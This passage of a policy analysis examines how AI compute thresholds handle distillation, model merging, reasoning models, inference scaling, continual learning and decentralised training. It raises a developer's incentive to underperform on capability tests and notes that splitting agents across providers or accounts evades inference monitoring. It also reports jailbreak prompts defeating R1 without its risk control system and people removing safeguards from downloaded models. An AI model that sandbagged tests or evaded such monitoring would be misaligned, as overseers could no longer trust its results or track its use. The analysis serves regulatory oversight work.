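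*Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) attributes DeepSeek-R1's gains to the mixture-of-experts design and many engineering improvements, and notes that Google had used the design for translation in 2020. Because the gains did not come from a sudden breakthrough, a regulator should expect more of them.

A fixed threshold can also become too low for its purpose. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reports that the compute used to train the leading models has doubled about every six months, and cites a recommendation to raise the EU threshold to 10²⁶. No formula adjusts the figure. At Ansari's rate, a threshold meant to cover only the leading models would have to rise 64-fold in three years. Over the same period, a threshold meant to cover every model with a particular dangerous ability would have to fall about 16-fold, based on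 the earlier estimate that better algorithms have the same effect as doubling compute every nine months. No single threshold can serve both purposes, so a legislature has to decide which group of models to cover.

Designation is the EU's best response to models that achieve high capability with little compute. When DeepSeek released R1, the model roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on the AIME (79.8% against 79.2%), so the Commission would have had a good argument for designating it despite its low compute. That argument would be much weaker today because newer models are far more capable. The distilled models would have been harder to designate even in 2025, since they were less capable than R1 and it was less clear who their provider was.

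### Merging

Users can also merge models, most simply by averaging their parameters. This tends to work when the models derive from the same base model, because their corresponding parameters still have similar functions.

DeepSeek's releases are well suited to merging. By the middle of 2025, the company had published six models with V3's architecture. *Assembly of Experts* describes new models, called Chimera, that researchers outside DeepSeek made by merging some of these.

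The EU's rule on merging does not settle whether to count a shared base once or several times. If V3, R1 and two of their siblings were merged, an official who added their full totals would get more than 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is above the threshold. But all four include the same 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP of pre-training, and if the official counts it once, the merged model is probably far below the threshold. To count correctly, the official has to know that the four models share a base.

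### Family trees on Hugging Face

R1's descendants are a small part of a much wider practice of building models from other models. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) collected the records of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. They traced descent using tags in which developers name the model they started from and say whether the new one is a fine-tune, a merge, an adapter (a small set of added parameters) or a quantised copy.

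One of the trees they drew starts with IBM's Granite 3.1 model and contains 146 derivatives over five generations. Granite has eighteen direct descendants, but only two of those have descendants of their own. Other families are much deeper, with some reaching nearly 40 generations.

Long chains are nevertheless uncommon. Laufer and colleagues counted 191,072 links from a parent to a fine-tuned child, 40,922 chains of three generations and 10,965 of four. Each fine-tuned model in this part of the analysis has only one parent, so about 21% of the fine-tunes have a recorded grandparent and about 6% have a recorded great-grandparent. Most were therefore made directly from a model with no recorded fine-tuning. Merges were considerably rarer than other derivatives.

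The records become less informative further down a family. A parent's model card, the document that describes a model, is on average about twice as long as its child's, and about 30% of derivatives have cards whose wording suggests that software wrote them. About 15% of children have a different licence from their parent, usually one with fewer restrictions, and sometimes in apparent breach of the parent's terms. If a regulator relied on licences to pass duties down a chain of models, many of those duties would therefore be lost.

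The study can count only the relationships that developers report, so a fine-tune whose maker left out the tag looks like a new model. About a third of all models have no card, and most of these have no recorded relatives, which makes their origins the hardest to check. The four kinds of relationship do not include distillation, so a tree built from these tags shows the distilled Qwen model descending from Alibaba's model and omits its teacher, R1. The study also describes no tag for training compute. The 40 generations are therefore good evidence that long chains exist, but they cannot show how much compute went into one or how much more capable the last model is than the first.

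### The distillation disputes of 2026

DeepSeek owned R1, the teacher model, and described its distillation openly. The disputes of 2026 are about companies that allegedly trained on the outputs of someone else's model without permission.

In February, Anthropic alleged that DeepSeek, MiniMax and another Chinese developer had run a campaign to copy its model Claude, with more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts (Rowe, 2026, *Anthropic Alleges DeepSeek, MiniMax Trained Models With Claude*). On 8 September, three American agencies, the NSA, the FBI and CISA, accused Chinese companies of "aggressive, industrial-scale distillation" (Financial Express, *What is AI distillation*). The next day, China's commerce ministry called the claims groundless and described distillation as a common and neutral technique, according to the state-linked *Global Times* (Chen and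 Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*).

On 30 September, OpenAI accused the Chinese company Moonshot of distillation (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). OpenAI said it had found related activity across more than 15,000 users and linked a core group of them to Moonshot, which had earlier denied building its models this way. Anonymous sources later claimed that DeepSeek and Moonshot had relied heavily on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to train their newest models. According to IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities Through Distillation*, nobody has published server logs, account records or training data to support this, and similar outputs do not prove that one model learned from another.

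The accusations and denials are on record, but the copying has not been established. Even if all the accounts were fraudulent, the public would not know how much the exchanges improved any model. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the disclosures do not measure how much distillation contributes to Chinese AI as a whole. The American companies among the accusers also have a commercial interest in the answer, because they compete with the Chinese companies, whose leading models are often free to download.

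American developers may also reuse Chinese models. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) repeats a claim in the *South China Morning Post* that the American company Thinking Machines used other models, including one of Moonshot's, to generate early training data for its Inkling model.

Whether the accusations are true makes little difference for compute thresholds. If each of the 16 million exchanges were as long as one of DeepSeek's samples, they would contain about 86 billion tokens. Training a model of V3's size once on all of them would take 1.9 × 10²² FLOP, about 0.6% of the compute used for V3's pre-training. A regulator monitoring training compute would not notice a campaign twenty times larger than the one behind the distilled Qwen models.

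Some distillation is unintentional. Guo and colleagues say that DeepSeek did not deliberately include synthetic data in V3's pre-training, but that some of the web pages it collected contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, and that V3 may have learned from them indirectly. Nearly every developer that trains on recent web pages probably has the same problem, and none of them could list every model that its own model learned from.

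### Counting the teacher's compute

The EU does not count the compute used to train the teacher towards the student's total. Counting it would help most when the teacher is much larger than the student. Any model distilled from a teacher that took 10²⁶ FLOP to train would then be above the threshold.

That is also the main objection. If the teacher were that large, even a model with 1.5 billion parameters would acquire the full set of risk duties, however poor it was at everything except mathematics. The legislature could count the teacher only above a minimum number of samples, but there is no obvious place to set that minimum. DeepSeek used 800,000 samples, while the researchers mentioned in the first section made a highly capable model with 1,000.

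A discount would avoid treating the student as though it had repeated all of the teacher's training. Pistillo and Villalobos suggested that the EU, like the United States, assume that reusing a model reduces the training compute needed by up to ten times. Lowering the EU threshold to 10²⁴ FLOP for such models would cover the distilled Qwen2.5-32B, but it would also cover a great many ordinary models whose developers used a larger model to write some of the training data.

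Under any formula, the developer needs to know the teacher's compute, but companies with closed models usually keep that figure secret. A developer that had copied a model without permission would also have a reason not to report the teacher. Ansari observes that the EU and the United States have relied on developers' own compute figures, with no independent technical check for distillation or fine-tuning. The teacher's compute is therefore more useful as a reason to test a student model than as an automatic trigger for every duty.

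### Recording a model's ancestry

A more modest rule would require anyone who publishes a modified model to name the models whose weights or outputs were used to make it, and to report the compute and data used in the latest step. An official could then add up the compute and data across the chain without asking the last developer to reconstruct the earlier steps.

Hugging Face is an obvious place to keep such records, since its tags already contain some of this information. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023) called the company a potential "chokepoint" for AI policy when it hosted about 300,000 models, and it hosted six times as many by the time of Laufer and colleagues' study. Hugging Face could require developers to fill in the fields for parent, teacher and compute before it publishes their models. This would take the student in the earlier examples a few minutes.

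The records would still be incomplete, because developers can publish elsewhere or keep a model private. They can also enter false information in a mandatory field. An official could check a claimed parent by comparing the two models' parameters, since fine-tuned and merged models usually closely resemble the models they came from. This would not work for distillation, because the student is trained to reproduce the teacher's answers, not its parameters.

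Even an honest developer can find it hard to record which model produced a dataset. DeepSeek describes its 800,000 samples as the work of R1, but an intermediate version of R1 generated most of the roughly 600,000 reasoning samples, and DeepSeek used V3 to judge some of the answers. Many of the other 200,000 samples came from V3's training data. A form with room for only one "teacher" would misdescribe this dataset, even though a single company made it and documented it with unusual care.

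### Duties on whoever releases the base model

Another approach is to regulate the few companies at the start of the chain. Alibaba, Meta and DeepSeek are easy to find and can afford to test their models. Regulators could require them to measure, before releasing a base model, what it can do both in its original form and after a typical fine-tune.

The R1 paper gives a good reason for such a test. DeepSeek runs R1 with a separate risk control system that screens conversations, but people who download the parameters do not get that system. On DeepSeek's test of prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards, R1 gave unsafe answers 85.9% of the time without the system and 4.3% with it. Guo and colleagues advise others who use the model to add similar controls, and warn that further fine-tuning could weaken its built-in protections. A regulator who tested only DeepSeek's own service would therefore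 learn little about the model that others download and modify.

But a base developer cannot test for techniques and teacher models that do not exist yet. Alibaba released Qwen2.5 before DeepSeek published R1, so it could not have measured the effect of training Qwen2.5 on R1's samples, and it could not recall the copies afterwards. If the law made Alibaba responsible for every later use, Alibaba might stop publishing its models, like the large company under Scherer's Act.

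Developers of closed models have more control because each request passes through their computers. According to IBTimes UK, Anthropic said new safeguards had cut the data that distillers obtained by 90% to 99%, and that it often banned accounts within two hours of a campaign's start. Nobody outside the company appears to have confirmed these figures. If developers had to report large campaigns, regulators would at least learn about distillation that compute records cannot show. The reports would not cover companies that buy records of other people's conversations, a practice that Tom's Hardware says is already happening.

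### Leaving small modifiers alone

There is a good case for exempting most people who modify models. Reviewing each of the 191,072 fine-tunes in the Hugging Face data for just one hour would take more than a hundred people a year. Almost all of that work would be wasted, because a typical derivative is a narrower version of an existing model. Laufer and colleagues found, for example, that fine-tuned models usually support fewer languages than their parent models. Modifiers would also face costs, and many are students and volunteers who could not afford a safety evaluation.

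The history of R1 supports basing this exemption on the size of the developer rather than the size of the modification. DeepSeek used very little compute to distill R1 into Qwen, but it was already a well-known company that provided two large models. A law could exempt newcomers and still require any company that provides a general-purpose model to test and document its significant modifications of other companies' models, even when those modifications use less than one-third of the original model's training compute. This requirement would have covered all six distilled models that DeepSeek released in January 2025.

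It would not cover a volunteer who removed the safeguards from one of them. A rule against that would have to be based on what the volunteer did to the model rather than how much compute the volunteer used.

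## Reasoning models and capability added after pre-training

DeepSeek turned V3 into R1 by training it to reason at length before answering, which added only about 5% to its training compute. OpenAI had introduced this kind of model four months earlier with o1. Reasoning models weaken compute thresholds in two ways. Their developers need less training compute to reach a given level of ability, and users can raise that level further by letting the models compute for longer, but no threshold counts this extra compute.

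### From o1 to GPT-5

A reasoning model writes out its working, called a chain of thought, before answering. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), o1 learned through reinforcement learning to correct its own mistakes, break hard steps into easier ones and change its approach when one isn't working. OpenAI has not published its full training method, but DeepSeek's account of R1 gives a good idea of it. Rewarding correct final answers also makes the kind of working that led to them more likely.

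Lengthening the chain of thought takes more inference compute, about 2 × N operations for each additional token. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) calls this sequential scaling. In parallel scaling, the model answers the same question many times and a program picks one answer. OpenAI tried parallel scaling on the 2024 AIME, the mathematics competition that DeepSeek also used.

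| Model | One attempt | Most common of 64 answers | Best of 1,000 answers, chosen by a scoring program |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.3% | 13.4% | Not reported |
| o1 | 74.4% | 83.3% | 93% |

All three o1 scores come from the same trained model, so training compute is the same in each column. (DeepSeek compared R1 with a later version of o1, which scored 79.2%.) The returns to inference compute diminish, however. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues' theory reproduces a pattern from earlier experiments, in which accuracy rises by about the same amount each time inference compute doubles. Going from one attempt to 64 takes six doublings, so o1 gained about 1.5 percentage points per doubling. The rise to 93% came from four more doublings and a different way of picking the answer, so it doesn't belong on the same curve.

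OpenAI's next large model, GPT-4.5, came out in February 2025 without reasoning training. It scored 137.6 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's combined measure of many benchmarks. The older o1 scored 142.7, and GPT-5, a reasoning model released in August 2025, scored 150. Since September 2024 the best score on the index has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without reasoning training.

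That comparison is a little unfair to the older approach, because developers moved their effort to reasoning models and Epoch's series of leading non-reasoning models ends with GPT-4.5. DeepSeek's V3 and R1 allow a fairer comparison because they share the same pre-training. V3 scored 133.1, and R1 scored 139.7 with about 5% more compute, a gain equal to more than a year of progress at the slower rate.

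### How much compute GPT-5 took

OpenAI has not published the training compute of GPT-4.5 or GPT-5. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that GPT-5 probably used less compute than GPT-4.5, which would make it the first GPT model to use less than its immediate predecessor.

Until 2024, most developers used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. With the new reasoning methods, tripling post-training compute became at least as useful as tripling pre-training compute, and it cost far less because the starting amount was so small. Epoch estimates that a developer using these methods could cut pre-training compute about tenfold without losing performance. In its illustration, a model with $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of the new post-training matches one with $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of the older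 post-training.

OpenAI could have made a better model by applying the new methods to one as large as GPT-4.5, but Epoch thinks the company lacked the time. Experiments on a larger model are slower and take more compute, and the new methods also need large amounts of good data that somebody has to design and collect. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were ahead in coding. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes the Epoch analyst Josh You, who believes OpenAI considered it "a big disaster" that GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model.

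Epoch calls its conclusion very likely, but the evidence is indirect. The estimate of a tenfold saving is based on limited data and varies with the benchmark. The comparison also covers only the final training run. If it included experiments, GPT-5 would probably have used more compute than GPT-4.5, because OpenAI's estimated spending on research and training compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. The EU also excludes most of this experimental work from a model's compute total.

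Epoch also predicted that the dip would be brief. By one estimate, developers could increase reasoning training tenfold every four months, so improving a model this way would soon take up a large part of the compute budget. GPT-6 would then probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5.

The evidence from 2026 fits this prediction but is thin. Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026) reports that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on 100,000 processors for 90 to 120 days. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* assumes that Nvidia's H800 chips achieve 15–35% of their peak speed in pre-training. If Astra was trained on H800s at that rate, its training used between 1.2 × 10²⁶ and 3.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Newer chips would raise the estimate. A large share of reinforcement learning would lower it, since Epoch assumes that chips achieve only 5–20%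 of peak speed in reinforcement learning.

The researcher Ryan Greenblatt speculated, based on Anthropic's overall supply of compute, that training Claude Mythos took about 10²⁷ FLOP. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* repeated his figure but found no reliable estimates for recent models. In July 2026, Epoch AI still listed the training run for xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, as the largest known.

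The leading models therefore still seem to use high training compute, but training compute is a much poorer guide to models a little behind them. If 10²⁶ FLOP costs $100 million, the price Pistillo and Villalobos used, the two models in Epoch's illustration would take about 2 × 10²⁶ and 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. They perform equally well, but only the first exceeds California's threshold. A better rule for aggregating compute would not help, because the second model's total is already complete and correct.

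### What the thresholds count

Reinforcement learning is training, so officials can add its compute to the training total. California's SB 53 mentions it by name, and the European Commission counts any later training by the same provider. The Commission allows developers to estimate compute from processor hours, but the estimate will be too high if a developer assumes that chips run as efficiently in reinforcement learning as in pre-training.

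Most of what happens after training doesn't count.

| Way of adding capability | Counts towards 10²⁵ FLOP in the EU? | Counts towards 10²⁶ in California? |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | Yes | Yes |
| Using a model to write private training data | Yes | Unclear |
| Reasoning for longer before answering | No | No |
| Connecting a search engine or other tool | No | No |
| Storing notes from earlier sessions | No | No |
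| Running several copies of a model as a group of agents | No | No |

Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, surveyed threshold regimes in September 2026 and concluded that none attaches a duty to inference. His table covers only the EU's AI Act, the revoked Executive Order 14110 and a British code of practice that is not law. It omits California, New York and Illinois, but adding them would not change the result. California's SB 53 does count computing power used for "other material modifications", and a lawyer might argue that connecting a model to tools is one, but that would add almost nothing to the total.

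The conclusion is a little too broad in other respects. The EU counts inference when a developer uses it to generate private training data. Annex XIII of the AI Act lists a model's autonomy and the tools it can access among the criteria for designation, so the Commission can consider them even though they add nothing to the compute total. Once a model exceeds a threshold, some duties concern its use, such as reporting serious incidents. A more accurate conclusion is that no law makes the amount of inference a trigger.

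The AI Act's wording adds another difficulty. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, points out that the Act's rules for the most capable AI apply to "models", while much of the risk may come from systems and agents built around them. He thought the phrase "cumulative compute used for training" would have to be read quite broadly to cover the new sources of capability.

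### Models that keep learning

Developers normally stop changing a model's parameters when they release it, apart from occasional updates. The model can use whatever a person types during a session, up to a limit called the context window, but it keeps nothing afterwards unless other software stores it. With continual learning, the model would keep updating its parameters during use.

In December 2025, *When AI Models Can Continually Learn* (Wilf-Townsend, 2025) described models that could learn from everyday use. No laboratory had yet released a general-purpose model that could do this, but some developers had taken partial steps. The coding company Cursor updated one of its models several times a day, and several developers offered memory features that carried information about a user into later sessions.

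A rule that requires an assessment must specify when to do it, such as at the end of training, at release, or after a modification above a certain size. A model that learns continually has none of these clear points after its first release. It keeps changing slightly, so an earlier test gradually becomes less informative, with no clear point at which it becomes invalid. Wilf-Townsend notes that if each customer's copy learns separately, there will be at least as many models as users.

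Compute thresholds would be especially poor at detecting the change. Suppose a firm's copy of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 learns from a million tokens a day. This takes 4.2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP a day, so the firm would need roughly 14,000 years to exceed one-third of the original training compute and become a provider under the EU's test.

Continual learning could also mean that the people who change a model are not the ones who understand it. In Wilf-Townsend's example, a developer trains a model not to discriminate by race, a software company adapts it for insurers, and an insurance agent's daily use unintentionally teaches it to discriminate. The agent may have had no way to detect the problem they caused. The developer has the expertise but no longer controls what the model learns.

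Wilf-Townsend argues that this would weaken entity-based rules too, because they tend to cover what a developer does before release. The effect depends on where the copies run. If they stay on the developer's servers, a law could require the developer to test a sample of them regularly or to limit what they can learn. If they run on a customer's own computers, the developer would have no access to them, and continuous monitoring by anyone else could expose the customer's private data.

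### Capability tests as triggers

Legislatures could respond to all of this by testing what a system can do, instead of adding up the work that went into it. A capability-based trigger would bring duties into force if

S(model, tools, budget) > T

where S is the score on a specified test, the budget is the amount of inference compute allowed, and T is the threshold. As under the May 2024 version of SB 1047, the number and order of the steps would not matter, and an evaluator would need no record of them.

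The AI Act already has a version of this trigger. According to Caputo, Article 51 covers a model if evaluations show "high impact capabilities", whatever its training compute. But a company cannot plan around "high impact" as it can around a compute threshold, so a working trigger would need a list of tests, passing scores and instructions for running them.

The developer is the obvious party to run the tests, because it has the model before anyone else and knows how to get the best performance out of it. But it also has a reason not to try hard if a high score brings expensive duties. Outside evaluators don't have this conflict of interest, but they need access and may be less skilled at using a new model. Developers could sensibly test every model that qualifies, while outsiders repeat the tests on those that score just below the threshold.

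The first tests would have to happen after most of the training but before release, since there is nothing to test before then. A later change could make the results out of date. Some companies' safety policies schedule retesting, but a company that connects someone else's model to new tools may have no such policy, and it may be the only one with access to the complete system.

### Deciding which models to test

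The trigger is circular unless something else selects which models to test. Officials cannot know which models are capable enough to need testing until somebody has tested them, and they cannot test all 1.86 million models in Laufer and colleagues' data. Caputo raised this problem about the AI Act, asking whether every general-purpose model would be evaluated and how the AI Office would divide its limited resources. He suspected that regulators were implicitly relying on a short list of well-known companies, and that the compute threshold would matter more in practice than a presumption should, because it supplies a definite cutoff.

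The usual reply, which Heim and Koessler gave, is to use compute to choose which models to test, and to use the test results to decide which duties apply. This makes the workload manageable. Epoch AI projected about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030. A government could probably arrange thirty thorough evaluations, but for two hundred it would need a much larger office or a higher threshold.

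The reply solves the logical problem, because a filter doesn't need to measure capability exactly. But the models that the filter leaves out go untested, and reasoning training has made some of them quite capable. A filter at 10²⁵ FLOP would have left out R1, which took about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and scored 2.1 points above GPT-4.5 on Epoch's index, though the uncertainty ranges overlap.

Public benchmarks could catch many of these cases. Epoch, which is not a regulator, could include R1 in its index because anyone could download the model. An official could require the more expensive tests of dangerous abilities for any model that exceeds the compute threshold or scores above a certain level on such an index. This would still miss models that companies use only internally, and specialised models that are mediocre at everything except one dangerous task.

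### How test conditions change the result

A score also depends on what the evaluator allows the model to use. In an early example from 2024, OpenAI entered a version of o1 with extra programming training in the International Olympiad in Informatics. It scored 213 points with the 50 submissions per problem that human contestants get, and 362 points, above the gold medal threshold, with 10,000 submissions per problem.

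More recent models show smaller but still useful differences. OpenAI sells "Pro" versions that use more compute on each answer. On Epoch's index, GPT-5.2 Pro scored 1.8 points higher than GPT-5.2 in December 2025, and GPT-5.5 Pro scored 3.0 points higher than GPT-5.5 the following April. The uncertainty ranges overlap in both cases, but three points is about eleven weeks of progress at the recent rate.

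The best example is GPT-6 Astra's result on ARC-AGI-3, which puts a model in an unfamiliar game without instructions. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* reports that Astra scored 62.7% in the standard setup and 99.9% in one that let it keep its reasoning from one move to the next. If a law had set a threshold of 80% on this test, whether it covered Astra would have depended on the setup.

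Both scores are legitimate. The standard setup tests every company's model the same way, which is useful for ranking them. A regulator who wants to know what people could do with Astra should use the best setup that a determined customer could reasonably build, and the second score is much closer to what that setup would produce.

An evaluator can't test every setup. To estimate the effect of longer reasoning, she could run the test at several compute budgets and extrapolate, since accuracy often rises steadily with the logarithm of compute. If a model scored 50% with one attempt and gained two points with each doubling of attempts, she would expect about 70% with a thousand. This estimate is rough, because some abilities appear suddenly as inference compute grows. Extrapolation doesn't work for tools, because one new piece of software may make a previously impossible task possible. A legislature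 should therefore set T somewhat below the level that worries it, and require a new test when a major tool or a much larger inference budget becomes available.

### Monitoring large-scale inference

A legislature could instead regulate inference, but it would have to choose what to count. A model's total inference compute is a poor choice because it mostly measures popularity. A model with 100 billion active parameters that writes a billion 1,000-token answers a day would use 2 × 10²³ FLOP daily. It would reach 10²⁶ FLOP after 500 days without becoming more capable.

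The compute used on a single task is a better measure of what a system can accomplish, but it brings back the problem of adding up small steps. According to Infobae, Astra can divide a hard task among several agents, with one coordinating the others. Suppose a law requires a report on any task that uses more than 10²¹ FLOP, and a customer assigns 10,000 agents to one problem. If each agent generates a million tokens with the model above, it uses 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, so together they use 2 × 10²¹, twice the threshold.

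A provider that counts by request or by agent will not report this task. One that counts by account will, but it will also report a large company whose 10,000 employees are working on unrelated tasks. If the customer splits the agents equally between two providers, each counts exactly 10²¹, which does not exceed the threshold.

Providers already collect much of the information such a law would need. Ansari examined twenty ways of monitoring, verifying or restricting inference and judged that fifteen already have some commercial basis. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon record the tokens used in each request, count reasoning tokens separately, and can link requests to an account. None offers a measure of each request's energy use. Ansari based his ratings largely on the companies' own documentation. A second rater checked seven of the twenty and agreed exactly on five.

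Providers may not keep inference records long enough for an investigation. OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default, and some customers can arrange for it to keep none. Longer storage would help regulators, but it would also give providers and governments more access to people's private conversations. This privacy concern is greater with inference than with training runs.

Regulators could also get information from cloud companies. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) finds that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of their hardware, and that OpenAI split its 2025 compute roughly evenly between inference and R&D. A cloud company therefore knows how many chips these developers rent from it, but it can't tell from that number alone how much of the work is inference. A fixed limit on hardware would also become less meaningful over time. Epoch AI's *Data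 Insights* estimates that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

Ansari acknowledges that most of the measures depend on a cooperative provider. He rates none of them adequate against a provider with the resources of a state, and a user can spread requests over many accounts. Monitoring inference would therefore work best as an extra duty on large developers that other rules already cover. They could report, for example, their largest internal uses of agents, where they control both the model and the records. This monitoring would not reach someone who downloads R1 and runs it on her own computers, where she can add tools, memory and more agents without sending a request to any provider.

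## Training spread across many small sites

R1 was trained in a large data centre, wherever people run it today. Since 2024, groups have also trained models from scratch on machines in several countries, connected over the ordinary internet. No single site in such a run looks like a major AI project, so a regulator who watches only the biggest data centres may miss the run.

### How separate sites train one model

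Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* explains that chips training a model together normally sit in one building because they update one another several times a second. Home internet connections are far too slow for this. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that training a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 this way at a typical home upload speed would take about 5,000 years.

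Newer methods get around the problem by exchanging updates much less often. Each site starts with an identical copy of the model and trains it for a while on its own share of the data. It then works out how far each parameter has moved. The sites average these changes and apply the average to the model they started from, which gives all of them the same new copy for the next round. In the simplest version, with k sites,

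new parameter = old parameter + (change₁ + change₂ + … + changeₖ) / k

If a parameter starts at 0.50 and training at three sites leaves it at 0.50, 0.53 and 0.56, the average change is 0.03 and every site continues from 0.53.

Copies of the model drift apart between exchanges, which makes training less efficient. Epoch AI reports that going from one site to eight hurts performance as much as cutting training compute by a factor of 1.5. If every further eightfold increase had the same effect, a run across 10,000 sites would need about six times the compute of a single-site run to match its performance. A model trained this way is therefore probably less capable than its total training compute suggests. This makes a compute threshold stricter than intended for such models, which is the safer error.

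### INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B

*INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024) describes a training run that the company Prime Intellect organised in October and November 2024. Thirty independent providers contributed computers on three continents, and up to 112 Nvidia H100 chips worked at once. The sites trained separately for about 38 minutes between exchanges of model updates.

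Prime Intellect chose who could take part, whereas *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports on a larger run that anyone with suitable hardware could join or leave. A program called a validator checked whether each participant's update improved the model, and the run combined at most 20 updates per round. Participants earned rewards through a blockchain, a shared public ledger. The organisers expected each participant to have at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips, which are made for data centres rather than personal computers.

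| | INTELLECT-1 | Covenant-72B |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 10 billion | 72 billion |
| Training tokens | 1 trillion | About 1.1 trillion |
| Contributors | 30 | At least 70 |
| Training compute | 6 × 10²² FLOP | About 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP |
| Share of 10²⁵ FLOP | 0.6% | 4.8% |
| Share of 10²⁶ FLOP | 0.06% | 0.48% |
| Score on MMLU | 32.7% | 67.1% |

The scores come from Lidin and colleagues, who tested both models in the same way. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam on which random guessing gets about 25%, so INTELLECT-1 did only slightly better than chance. In its developers' tests, which included worked examples, it scored 37.5%. That put it between the 7-billion- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Meta's first LLaMA model, which were trained on the same number of tokens as INTELLECT-1.

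Covenant-72B did much better. It slightly beat the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on MMLU (67.1% against 65.6%), despite training on little more than half as many tokens, but lost on two tests of common-sense reasoning. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is not fully controlled, because the models were trained on different data. Llama 2 also dates from 2023, so the result shows that this kind of training can produce a respectable model, but not that it can produce a leading one.

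Neither run comes near the main legal thresholds. Covenant-72B does exceed 10²³ FLOP, so the European Commission would probably consider it a general-purpose model. Its open-source licence would exempt its provider from some of the basic duties.

### One plan for one model

These runs are diffuse but not very discrete. Unlike the contributors to scikit-learn, everyone in the Covenant run knew they were working on the same model, and they all used the same software. The organisers also adjusted the run as it progressed. They lengthened the training schedule when fewer participants joined than expected, and changed another setting when progress stalled.

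The runs also illustrate how training could be discreet, since this kind needs no single conspicuous building. Neither group was hiding, though. Prime Intellect ran a public dashboard throughout, and Lidin and colleagues could count the Covenant participants from the blockchain.

INTELLECT-1 became more discrete after pre-training, when its developers used a model from Meta without Meta needing to coordinate with them. They fine-tuned several versions of INTELLECT-1, merged some of them, and trained on the token predictions of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which had taken more than 600 times as much compute to train.

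Each pre-training run produced one model, so adding up compute by model is easy in principle. A rule that counted compute by participant would miss Covenant-72B, because its total divided among 70 participants is less than 7 × 10²¹ FLOP each.

On average, 24.4 participants submitted an update in each round of the Covenant run, but the organisers' system used only 16.9 of these updates. If all the participants did equal work, together they used about 6.9 × 10²³ FLOP, 44% more than the standard formula gives. The European Commission counts compute used to generate rejected synthetic data but not compute used in failed experiments, and a rejected update could plausibly be treated like either.

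### Who is responsible

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) distinguishes two arrangements that people often confuse. In distributed training, one organisation coordinates work at several sites, as OpenAI did when it trained GPT-4.5 across more than one data centre. In decentralised training, a community supplies the computers and no central body coordinates them. Kryś and colleagues class INTELLECT-1 as decentralised but note that no project had yet become fully decentralised.

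A large company that uses several of its own data centres is as easy to identify as one that uses a single site. It may also have little reason to spread out. In *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, Epoch AI finds that an enormous training run across a dozen sites would be feasible, but expects developers to build much larger individual data centres first.

The two public runs also have obvious candidates for any legal duty in Prime Intellect and Covenant AI, the companies that organised them and published the models. The European Commission usually treats the coordinator of a joint project as the provider. It also counts training done on a provider's behalf, which seems to fit a company directing other people's chips. California's SB 53 is less clear because it depends on how much computing power a developer "has used", and a court would have to decide whether a coordinator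 uses volunteers' computers.

A fully decentralised run would be much harder to regulate. Participants would check one another's work and replace anyone who left, so there might be nobody for an official to question or order to stop. A legislature could put the duty on whoever publishes the finished model, which is probably the most practical choice. However, this would be too late for a rule requiring notice before training begins, and it would not cover a model the participants kept to themselves.

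### The distance from the largest runs

The small scale of these runs limits the practical risk for now. The largest training run known as of July 2026, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 1,000 times as much compute as Covenant-72B. Epoch AI found a gap of about the same size in December 2025, before the Covenant run was complete.

Epoch AI estimated that the compute used in internet-based training runs had been growing about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for the leading models. If both rates continued, the gap would close in about five and a half years, but Epoch AI thought this unlikely to happen this decade because it doubted that volunteers and small companies could gather enough chips. Covenant-72B appeared about sixteen months after INTELLECT-1 and used eight times as much compute. That is growth of roughly fivefold a year, no faster than the leading models, though two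 runs are too few to establish a trend.

The amount of computing power volunteers could supply is also uncertain. Epoch AI says that Folding@home, a project in which people lent their computers to simulate proteins, could at its peak perform about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days, twice the EU threshold. Kryś and colleagues caution against applying such figures directly to AI training, which is a very different kind of work.

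Barnett (2026) nevertheless argues in *The Closing Window* that limits on training are becoming harder to enforce as AI chips spread and training methods improve. This is compatible with Epoch AI's forecast. The compute needed for any given ability keeps falling, so a training run can remain far behind those of the leading companies and still produce a model that a government would want to examine.

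### Records that could reveal a run

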